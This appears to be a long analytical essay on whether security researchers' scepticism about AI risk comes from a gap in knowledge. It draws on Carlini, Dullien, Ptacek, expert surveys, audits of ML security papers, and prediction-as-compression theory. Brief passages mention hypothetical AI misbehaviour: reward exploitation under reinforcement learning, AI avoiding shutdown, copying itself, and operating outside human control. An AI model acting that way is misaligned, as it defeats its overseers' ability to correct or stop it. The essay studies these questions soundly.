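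A proof or a long record of similar failures can therefore stand in for a demonstration. Warnings of AI catastrophe had neither when LLMs first appeared, so a security researcher could consistently accept the quantum warning and reject the one about AI. But this rule applies only to claims that a particular flaw exists. If a vendor claims that its software has no flaws, the history of software is reason enough to disbelieve the claim, even before anyone finds a flaw. Similarly, a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence from someone who describes exactly how AI will kill everyone, but also needs evidence to conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

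### The record of machine learning in security

Machine learning had disappointed security people long before LLMs existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators used so few of the many machine-learning systems that researchers had published for detecting intrusions. Many of these systems learned what normal traffic looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful things unlike any of them. Ordinary traffic is also so varied that harmless oddities are common, and an operator told only that a connection is odd still has to work out whether it is an attack.

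False alarms make this much worse, because attacks are rare. Suppose that a network handles 10 million connections a day and that 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags only one harmless connection in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The detector classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless connections correctly, but it still raises about 10,000 false alarms and 10 real ones a day. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operator needs more than 100 full-time analysts to find those 10 attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless connection in a million. Sommer and Paxson contrasted this with online shops, where machine learning had succeeded partly because a bad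 book recommendation does almost no harm.

Attackers can also study the detector. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber examined an antivirus product that Cylance marketed as AI, and found that its model was strongly biased towards rating files as safe if they resembled a particular computer game. The researchers copied text from the game onto the end of malicious programs, which did not change what the programs did. The product then accepted all ten of the most common malicious programs of that May, and nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

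Someone who remembers this period has good reason to distrust a vendor who promises that AI will detect attacks. Dullien, for example, describes himself as a lifelong sceptic about using machine learning against adversaries. But the same experience is a poor guide to whether AI can carry out attacks, because an attacker can tolerate a very high error rate. If a model proposes a thousand exploits and 999 fail, the attacker can run them all and keep the one that works.

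A model can be too unreliable to guard a network and still be good at breaking into one. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who specialises in attacking neural networks, illustrates this with CyberGym, a set of about a thousand programs with known flaws. In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), he reports that the best model found about 13 per cent of the flaws when the benchmark came out. Later that year, Sonnet 4.5 found 66 per cent when it had 30 attempts at each. He considers the extra attempts fair because it is trivial to tell whether an attack has succeeded.

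### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI-risk researchers to borrow a different habit from security, one that makes people more worried. Schneier named it the "security mindset", and it means looking at any system and asking how somebody could make it fail. His example was a toy ant farm that came with a card to mail to the manufacturer, who would send back a tube of live ants. Schneier noticed that the company would send ants to anyone he named.

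Yudkowsky contrasts this habit with ordinary paranoia, in which a designer adds a defence for each attack she imagines. If she worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, she encrypts it. With a security mindset, she would store only hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords that a computer can use to check a login but can't easily reverse. Her system's safety would then depend on fewer assumptions. lc agrees, and complains that both characters in the fingerd story add patches when they should change the language or its compiler to prevent memory corruption.

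The two habits are compatible, because one is for deciding when to give credit for a reported flaw and the other is for deciding how far to trust a system that nobody has broken yet. But someone who only asks for proofs of concept will be much calmer about AI than someone who only asks how it might fail, even if both know the same things about neural networks.

Critics of Yudkowsky's advice object that neural networks are less brittle than software. Flipping one bit in a compiled program can crash it, whereas deleting some of an LLM's weights at random has little effect. They argue that if networks tolerate small errors this well, intuitions from computer security will exaggerate how easily a slightly flawed AI could lead to disaster.

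However, a system that tolerates random errors can still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. Imagine a simple network that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If we nudge every input up or down by 0.01 at random, the nudges mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each nudge so that they all move the total in the same direction, changing it by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

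Real image classifiers have a similar weakness. Carlini spent years showing audiences a picture of a cat, changed too slightly for a person to notice, that a network labels as guacamole. Such pictures often fool other networks too, even ones trained on different examples. In March 2025, Carlini wrote that researchers had made far too little progress against these attacks in a decade.

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if something searches for the flaw. A person trying to trick a chatbot does this, and reinforcement learning may too, by rewarding behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring. The critics have a point where nothing is searching. Carlini himself now says that nobody really had to worry about a classifier mistaking a cat for guacamole.

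### An expert who was wrong about language models

Carlini's change of mind is a good test of whether doubt about AI risk comes from misunderstanding neural networks, because he was an expert on them throughout. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2 with other researchers. Carlini went to represent Google and planned to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious.

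Carlini was right that GPT-2 would harm nobody, but he says he was right for the wrong reasons, which he considers worse than being wrong for the right ones. The model was safe only because it was incompetent. The people he disagreed with were worried about what later models might do, and they were right about that. A strict demand for a proof of concept can lead to the same mistake. Nobody in 2019 could have demonstrated serious harm with GPT-2, so a sceptic who required a demonstration would have correctly concluded that GPT-2 was harmless, but would have learned nothing about its successors.

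Carlini still regarded LLMs as toys after the release of GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights that could explain jokes. He recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that his reasons were partly technical. Around 2021 he thought it obvious that training on next-token prediction couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that it wouldn't give an LLM any internal world model, meaning a representation of the things a text describes, and that LLMs would therefore never be more than simple statistical predictors. Carlini knew a great deal about neural networks when he held this belief, which critics blame on ignorance of computer science.

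By his account, he changed his mind because LLMs became extremely useful in his own work and passed every limit he might have set for them. Neither reason was a discovery about how networks learn. He also avoids technical arguments when he tries to persuade others, because he suspects that most people choose a conclusion first and look for evidence afterwards.

Some of the objections he used to believe take technical knowledge to think of. One is that a network performs a fixed number of operations for each token, so it can't solve a problem that needs more steps. The premise is true, but a model that writes out 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers gets roughly 1,000 times as much computation. In this case, knowing how an LLM works gave him a reason for doubt, and he needed to learn more, or see a model reason at length, to drop it.

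Carlini changed his mind but remains uncertain. He compares the search for AI to an attempt to reach the moon, first with a tower and then with a hot-air balloon. Physics explains why both must fail, but he knows of no such law for LLMs. He still expects something to stop their exponential improvement, but admits he has no idea what. In early 2025 he thought LLMs might surpass experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He challenges doubters to write down the least impressive result that would change their minds, and has built a forecasting exercise in the same spirit.

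He began to worry about danger after he changed his mind about what LLMs could do, and his first worries were a security researcher's, such as fraud and surveillance becoming cheap. He expected these harms to come before extinction, if extinction came at all, because an AI able to kill everyone would be able to do lesser damage first. He acknowledged that this order gives little comfort if AI improves from useful to superhuman within weeks, or if society sees the lesser harms and does nothing.

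By November 2025 he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He still mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but wanted its critics to offer real counterarguments. When people said the book sounded like science fiction, he replied that people would have said the same of current LLMs five or ten years earlier.

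Carlini published his change of mind in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and he points out that he benefits financially if LLMs succeed. A sceptic might discount his testimony for that reason, though he may have taken the job because he had already changed his mind.

### Usefulness, and nothing more

In his June 2025 essay, Thomas Ptacek tries to convert his friends with evidence from practice. While dealing with a failure at work, he gave a model some log transcripts, and within seconds it spotted corrupted disk metadata on a machine he and his colleagues had been complaining about for months. He also describes programmers who give agents 13 tasks in the morning and review the results later. They throw out three, send five back with the kind of comments a junior developer would get, and accept five.

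*My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* deals only with writing software. He wrote about vulnerability research later, in 2026. He is inclined to believe the sceptics about art and music, and he doesn't let LLMs touch the systems his company's customers depend on. He also says he has no idea whether people will be better off after LLMs, and that things could get a lot worse. A reader could agree with all of this and still doubt that AI will become either general or dangerous.

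Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, a furious and funny reply on a software consultant's blog, in effect demands a proof of concept. Ptacek had quoted an unnamed friend who felt that colleagues without AI were standing still. The consultant asks why nobody demonstrates the gains if they are so large. The consultant asked readers for a recent example and eventually got one, which was "fine" but nowhere near what the friend had described. Other programmers' experiences were mixed. Nat Bennett reported that an LLM had fixed the biggest performance problem in an application after a couple of sentences of instruction, while also making an insane decision about error handling. Stefan Prandl's agent spent five hours trying to repair some tests and failed.

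The consultant is also suspicious of Ptacek's remark that people who tried LLMs more than six months earlier hadn't seen what serious users were doing. Enthusiasts had sounded just as confident six months earlier, when by this standard the tools weren't yet good enough. That is a fair criticism of the enthusiasts' judgement, but it doesn't show that they were still wrong in June 2025.

The two writers disagree about how much work a tool saves, which a controlled trial can measure. Their quarrel has little to do with understanding neural networks. The consultant grants that LLMs help with many tedious problems, and cringes when people call them stochastic parrots.

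A year later the argument among programmers had changed. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Charity Majors, who saw real and sudden leaps in what teams could do once they committed to AI. She thought the sceptics also had a point, because these teams were releasing code faster than their engineers could read it. That is an objection to how people use LLMs, and it presupposes that LLMs can write working programs.

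### A sceptic who trained his own networks

Dullien studied neural networks by training them, as the knowledge-gap explanation implies skeptics should. He published the first of his experiments on 4 July 2024 and his essay against AGI doom six days later.

He used networks in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or little or nothing if it is negative. When the input is a point in a picture, a single neuron acts like a crease in a sheet of paper. Many layers of neurons fold the sheet into flat facets, called polytopes. Within each facet the same neurons are active, so the whole network reduces to a series of matrix multiplications.

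In *Some experiments to help me understand Neural Nets better, post 3* (2025), Dullien tried to make a network memorise its training data instead of learning the pattern behind it. He trained it on 5,000 points, about 0.5%, of a 1,024 by 1,024 picture of a black ring on a white background. The network had 30 layers of 30 neurons, or about 27,000 weights. He thought this was easily enough for it to colour those points correctly and get the rest of the picture wrong, but it drew the ring, which greatly surprised him.

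He then repeated the experiment with less and less data, down to 312 points, or about 87 weights per point. The network hadn't completed the ring when the run ended, but it was still forming a ring rather than a scatter of dots. He called this a bit of a mystery.

A ring is far simpler than language, and the run was unfinished, so we don't know what the network would finally have drawn. But the experiment is evidence against a common reason for dismissing neural networks, the belief that anything with so many adjustable numbers must simply be storing its training data. Dullien saw this himself in April 2025 and published his essay against describing LLMs in human terms that July.

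He also pictures networks the same way as the people he disagrees with. He worked out his idea of folded paper on his own, and later found that others had written about it under another name. One such account is *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, a LessWrong post that drew on comments from Yudkowsky and from staff at Conjecture, an AI-alignment company. Yet he and Yudkowsky disagree completely about whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

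Using coding assistants did change one of Dullien's opinions. In *Understand Neural Nets better, post 5 of N* (2025), published five days after the July essay, he reports that a coding assistant had for the first time helped him speed up a program in a non-trivial way. The program took more than a minute to draw each picture of the facets, so he asked two assistants to make it faster without changing the results. Claude Code succeeded at the first attempt, while Gemini's version changed the output and needed a second prompt telling it to check its work. In December he wrote about teaching Claude to analyse crashes in C++ programs, and in the title he advised readers to ask their LLM for receipts.

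### Theory or use

Dullien changed his expectations about memorisation through study, but he still rejected the idea that an LLM could have goals or a will to survive. Carlini's case supports the knowledge-gap explanation more, because he held a false belief about what training on text could produce, and giving it up was part of his change of mind. But he gave it up after seeing what the models could do. He already had the education that the explanation says sceptics lack, and he could not have learned from a 2019 textbook what the models of 2025 would be like.

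Using LLMs seems to change people's minds mainly about whether the models are useful. For Ptacek, it changed nothing else. Carlini began to worry about danger only after asking what would happen if the models kept improving and criminals or governments could run them cheaply. Someone who uses an agent every day but never asks that question has no particular reason to become alarmed.

Three well-known men with blogs do not represent the security community. Even if someone had picked three converts at random and all three had credited hands-on use, the share of all converts who would credit it could be as low as 37 per cent, since at that share three out of three would still happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Only Carlini describes a reversal, and he was reconstructing his reasons several years later. People who change their minds in an interesting way are more likely to write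 about it. A security engineer who tried an LLM in 2019, found it useless and lost interest would have had no reason to publish an essay.

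## Surveys of opinion and audits of knowledge

A survey of the whole profession would be better evidence than a few essays. A search found none that asked security workers about artificial general intelligence or catastrophic AI risk, though one may exist. Surveys of these workers tend to ask about more immediate concerns. ISC2, a professional body for security workers, surveyed more than 1,100 of them. According to BetaNews' *Cybersecurity professionals believe AI will significantly affect their jobs* (2024), 88 per cent expected AI to affect their jobs significantly, now or soon, and 75 per cent were at least moderately concerned that people would use it for attacks. Few of them seem to have thought AI was a fad, but a person can give both answers and still think talk of extinction is absurd.

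### The closest available survey

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most had worked for the US government, and their most common field was technology policy. Only about 18 of them (16 per cent) listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. Even if those 18 were a random sample of security professionals, any percentage based on them would have a margin of error of about 23 points.

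The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected such a system in 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 per cent. But most respondents put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years at less than 1 per cent. Most of them would therefore have been classed as sceptics if the survey had covered only extinction, and as alarmed if it had covered only control.

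The respondents were not typical even of people who work in national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 people through its professional networks and took further names from those who replied. More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect it.

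In written comments, some respondents blamed ignorance for too much belief in AI rather than too much doubt. They complained that senior officials lacked the technical expertise to separate "promotional hype from technical reality", which left the government relying on what AI companies told it. Others thought their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was improving. One said that the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. If that is right, ignorance of AI leads people to misjudge it, but not consistently by doubting it.

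We can't tell from this evidence how many security people doubt that LLMs are useful, general or dangerous, or whether the doubters know less than their colleagues. To find out, somebody would have to ask a random sample of the profession about each of these doubts separately, test the same people on how networks learn, and record how much they use agents.

### The mistakes security researchers make

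Audits of published papers give better evidence about competence. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems, all from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors, and every paper contained at least three. In 90 per cent of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73 per cent, the model had benefited from information it wouldn't have in practice, for example because the researchers had trained a detector meant to catch future malware on a mix of old and new samples. The papers discussed only 22 per cent of their errors.

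To measure the damage, Arp and colleagues repeated some of the experiments. They trained a detector called Drebin on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and it caught 96 per cent of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 85 per cent. One of the features it relied on most to recognise a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to tell where an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that called every app harmless would catch no malware and still be right about 10,000 of the 11,000 apps, or 91 per cent.

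Another experiment tested VulDeePecker, a neural network that detects memory errors in source code. Its designers cut each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaced the numbers with placeholders, which sometimes made it impossible to tell whether the data would fit into the memory set aside for it. The network still scored well. But a simpler statistical model, 18 times smaller, found 96 per cent of the flaws, compared with the network's 82 per cent, at the same rate of false alarms. The simpler model used only short runs of tokens, so the network had probably not learned to follow the logic of the code either. In a third case, a simple count of network packets in each ten-second window detected an attack better than an elaborate set of neural networks, because the recorded attack was so conspicuous.

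All of these errors make machine learning look better than it is. A security researcher who commits them will tend to trust neural networks too much, and one who learns to spot them will rightly become more sceptical. The knowledge-gap explanation requires errors that make networks look worse than they are.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found some errors of that kind in a later audit, *Chasing Shadows*. They reviewed all 72 papers they could find on LLMs and security from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine errors specific to LLMs, and again every paper had at least one. Fewer than one in six of the errors were acknowledged in the papers.

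About 47 per cent of the papers drew conclusions about models they hadn't tested, often by generalising from a small model to larger ones. A sceptic might likewise come to believe that LLMs can't do something because an old or weak one couldn't. Researchers also cut off the input, so models couldn't find flaws in the code they weren't shown. Of 15 papers on finding flaws in code, eight used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens at a time, although about half of the flawed functions in three standard datasets are longer than that.

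The most common error, found in 74 per cent of the papers, was failing to identify the exact version of the model. Without it, two researchers could both test "GPT-4" and honestly report very different abilities. Evertz and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-4 the same task of recognising hateful posts, and one version identified 82 per cent of them while another identified 41 per cent.

Another common problem was leakage, where a model has already seen the test questions during training. It affected, or probably affected, 65 per cent of the papers. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately added a fifth of the test data to the training data of a small model, its score for finding flaws rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports sceptics who suspect that a model's impressive results are only memory. But Evertz and colleagues also looked for leakage in seven well-known models.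 They showed each one the first half of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public collection of flawed code and asked for the rest. None of the models reproduced any of them, so the test found no sign of leakage.

Neither audit compared security papers with papers by machine-learning specialists, who may make the same mistakes just as often. An error in a paper also doesn't prove that the researchers were ignorant of the problem. Companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on, for example, so even a careful researcher may be unable to rule out leakage. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 people who had worked on the papers in their audit. All 49 who replied agreed that their own paper might contain at least one of the errors, and 92 per cent of them said that security papers often test systems only in the laboratory. Most also agreed that the field paid too little attention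 to such problems.

Security researchers did most of the work on both audits, so some people in the field understand machine learning well enough to correct the field's mistakes. Neither audit included questions about AGI or catastrophe, so we don't know whether the researchers who made the most mistakes were the ones who doubted AI risk.

### What AI researchers think

Understanding neural networks does not seem to remove doubt about artificial general intelligence (AGI), since many AI researchers share that doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, with a report on the future of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches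 would produce AGI.

On this question, the security sceptics agreed with most of the AI researchers who replied. That is strong evidence that people who understand neural networks can hold this view. It is weaker evidence that the view is true, since the survey predates the models of 2026. The question was also broader than the headline, because it covered all current approaches and not just language models. But it concerned only scaling, so a researcher who expected AGI by 2035 from a mixture of larger models and new ideas could consistently answer "very unlikely".

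*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), one of the largest sources on timelines and extinction, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer, and the 69-year gap shows how far the wording of a question can move a forecast.

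The national-security practitioners expected AGI in 2032, 15 years before the first date the AI researchers gave, although they presumably knew less about neural networks. But they answered almost three years after the researchers, using a different definition, and most of them already worked on AI policy. Any of these could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that knowing less about neural networks makes people expect AGI sooner.

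Many AI researchers also took the danger seriously. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the 2,778 researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. One version asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which everyone survives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that about 20,000 researchers were invited, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought they took the point of view of people who already believed in existential risk. If others declined for the same reason, the survey missed some sceptics.

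Some researchers may have given numbers they had never thought about before. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which only 3 per cent expressed concern about existential risk, with similar results in universities and companies. A larger group worried about controlling future AI. A person can put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent when asked for a number and still not count it among their concerns.

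A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that surveys of worried experts suffer from self-selection, which Flake also suspects among leading figures in AI.

### Knowing networks and knowing the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured knowledge and opinion in the same people, which none of the larger surveys described above did. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and said whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

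Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms. But 63 per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), and 33 per cent even for the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests).

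Participants with these gaps also tended to be more doubtful about AI risk. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. This explanation attributes doubt to not knowing the arguments about risk, rather than to not knowing computer science. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, which is weak evidence against the idea that technical ignorance causes doubt. However, all participants had some training in it, so the survey can't show how learning the basics would affect a security analyst who starts with none.

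The link between knowing the arguments and worrying is also weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared is 0.05).

A handful of people might have produced even that. About 9 per cent of the participants were AI-safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field carried out the study. They know the vocabulary because it is their job, and they may have chosen the job because they were already worried. If a share *p* of a sample differs from everyone else by *a* on one scale and *b* on another, and the two scales are unrelated within each group, the whole sample will still show a correlation of

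r = p(1 − p) × a × b / (s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scales. The safety researchers scored about 1.7 points lower than the others on whether the risks are overstated, and the standard deviation was 1.19. Suppose that they also scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.3. (Those two numbers are guesses, but plausible ones for a five-point scale.) Then r = 0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.23. The whole correlation could come from about ten people, even if learning the term had never changed anyone's mind.

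Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to find out whether knowledge changes opinion. Each participant read one of four short texts, randomly assigned. One was an account of alignment by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and even very different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The texts also took only a few minutes to read, so participants could learn only a little from them.

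### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more intensive study in April and May 2023. For eight weeks, 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it studied each other's arguments. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The other two sceptics and all the worried participants were experts in the field. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

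The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent during the project, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Expressed as odds, the worried group's estimate was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Most of that small convergence came from the worried side, and many participants said that the arguments weren't what had moved them.

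The sceptics understood the case for worry, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

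This result counts against explaining doubt by ignorance, because the sceptics did the reading and barely changed their views. But there were only 22 participants, and they did not work in security. The organisers had also chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm opinions may be the hardest to persuade. A security engineer who has never thought about the question might respond differently to 80 hours of study.

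Like security people, the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their forecasts if somebody demonstrated dangerous capabilities in a real system. One of the questions that mattered most to them was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the best such questions would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. These forecasts date from 2023, three years before the attack on Hugging Face, so they record how the sceptics expected a demonstration to change their views at a time when there was little to demonstrate.

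## What theory says about learning to predict text

The knowledge-gap explanation assumes that security researchers would stop doubting AI risk if they learned the missing computer science. Whether they would stop depends on what that computer science implies about LLMs. The relevant results concern prediction, computation and learning, and some predate LLMs by decades.

### Prediction as compression

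Anyone who can predict a text can also compress it by giving shorter codes to more likely symbols. The ideal code for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits long, and arithmetic coding comes very close to this length.

Arithmetic coding turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose again that a network gives the words "return" and "address" probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the words in the vocabulary, in proportion to their probabilities. "Return" gets an eighth of the interval, say from 0.5 to 0.625. The sender then divides that piece among all the words that could follow, and "address" gets half of it, say from 0.5 to 0.5625. In binary, the numbers in this last piece are exactly those that begin 0.1000, so the sender needs to transmit only the digits 1000. The receiver runs the same network and makes the same divisions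 to recover the two words.

The message takes four bits, three for "return" and one for "address", the same amounts those words add to the cross-entropy loss. This holds for any message, because the width of the final piece is the product of all the probabilities, and −log₂ of a product is the sum of the separate losses. Rounding adds at most two bits, however long the message is. Pretraining searches for a network with lower loss, which is therefore also a better compressor. If the loss falls from 3 bits per token to 2, the compressed size of a million-token text can fall from about 3 million bits to 2 million.

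The equivalence also works in reverse, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. If a compressor needs ℓ extra bits to store a particular next symbol, we can treat it as a predictor that gives the symbol a probability of 2^(−ℓ). They used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to continue photographs from the left half of each row of pixels, and got mostly noise. Gzip is therefore a next-symbol predictor too, but nobody expects it to become generally intelligent, so the equivalence matters only if better compression eventually requires something like intelligence.

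### The ideal predictor

Gzip finds no pattern in the digits of π, for example, and a predictor that also finds none needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to encode each digit. But a short program can calculate them all, and a predictor that found this program would need no bits for any later digit.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would find every pattern a program can express. It combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simple explanations count for more. If q is any one of these programs, the probability S(x) that the mixture gives to a sequence x is at least q's own share, 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x). Taking logarithms gives

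−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor. It can exceed the total loss of any other predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program, however long the sequence is. If a 1,000-bit program can calculate π, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits over the first million digits, while a predictor that gives every digit the same probability loses 3.3 million bits.

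Marcus Hutter, one of Delétang's co-authors, extended this idea from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every program q that could be producing what it has observed so far, and chooses the policy π (here a rule for acting, not the number) that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward that π would earn if q were the world)

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, later proposed defining intelligence as the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

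Nobody can build AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor, because both would have to run every program, including those that never finish, and no general method can identify those in advance. AIXI also needs a reward and a way to search through possible actions, and a predictor has neither. The theory shows that better prediction never stops requiring new abilities, but not that gradient descent will find those abilities in a finite network.

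### A text model that compresses pictures

Delétang and colleagues tested how far real LLMs resemble general-purpose predictors. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that had trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of small greyscale patches cut from photographs. Each pixel was one of 256 shades. Chinchilla reduced the patches to 48.0 per cent of their size, about 3.8 bits per pixel, as if it were hesitating between 14 shades each time. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 per cent. On recordings of people reading audiobooks, Chinchilla reached 21.0 per cent and the audio format FLAC 30.3. (These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its abstract gives Chinchilla the even better figures of 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.)

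The model's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to pick up the regularities of each patch from the pixels it had already seen. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a text model can only stitch together phrases from its training data. But the regularities may have been simple, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar.

Predicting text doesn't always produce this ability. A network with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its size but more than doubled the size of the pictures. According to *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026), FLAC beats text-trained models on nearly all kinds of sound. FLAC shrank one collection of bird recordings about sixfold, while the language model shrank it only fourfold.

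Chinchilla is also a poor compressor in practice, because the receiver needs a copy of it. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes, so sending them with the pictures would make the compressed file more than 140 times as large as the original. It would save space compared with PNG only after about 1,300 gigabytes of pictures (140 / 0.105). The sender and receiver could avoid sending the weights by each training the same network from scratch as the data arrived, but that would take an enormous amount of computation.

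### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can demand more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but the network reads 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. This is a reason to doubt Hutchins's comparison of an LLM to a photocopier, and the common assumption that a network trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

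For small primes this is easy. But if each prime is 1,024 bits long, a network that can't factor the product will lose about 1,000 bits on every line, while one that can will lose almost nothing. The loss function would reward an ability that the writer doesn't have. (If the page listed the primes first, the network would only have to multiply.)

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a more realistic example. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down their patients' histories. One patient, a bat farmer, comes in with a cough and later has a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a network has to predict it, and the best way to do that is to work out how the disease develops.

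So learning to predict text doesn't limit a network to the ability of the writer. But this argument is about what a perfect predictor would need, and real networks are far from perfect. Suppose that in rock, paper, scissors you could see your opponent's next move in encrypted form. To win every round you would have to break the encryption, but you could win a third of them by guessing. The difficulty of a perfect score therefore doesn't show that a player with an ordinary score has great ability.

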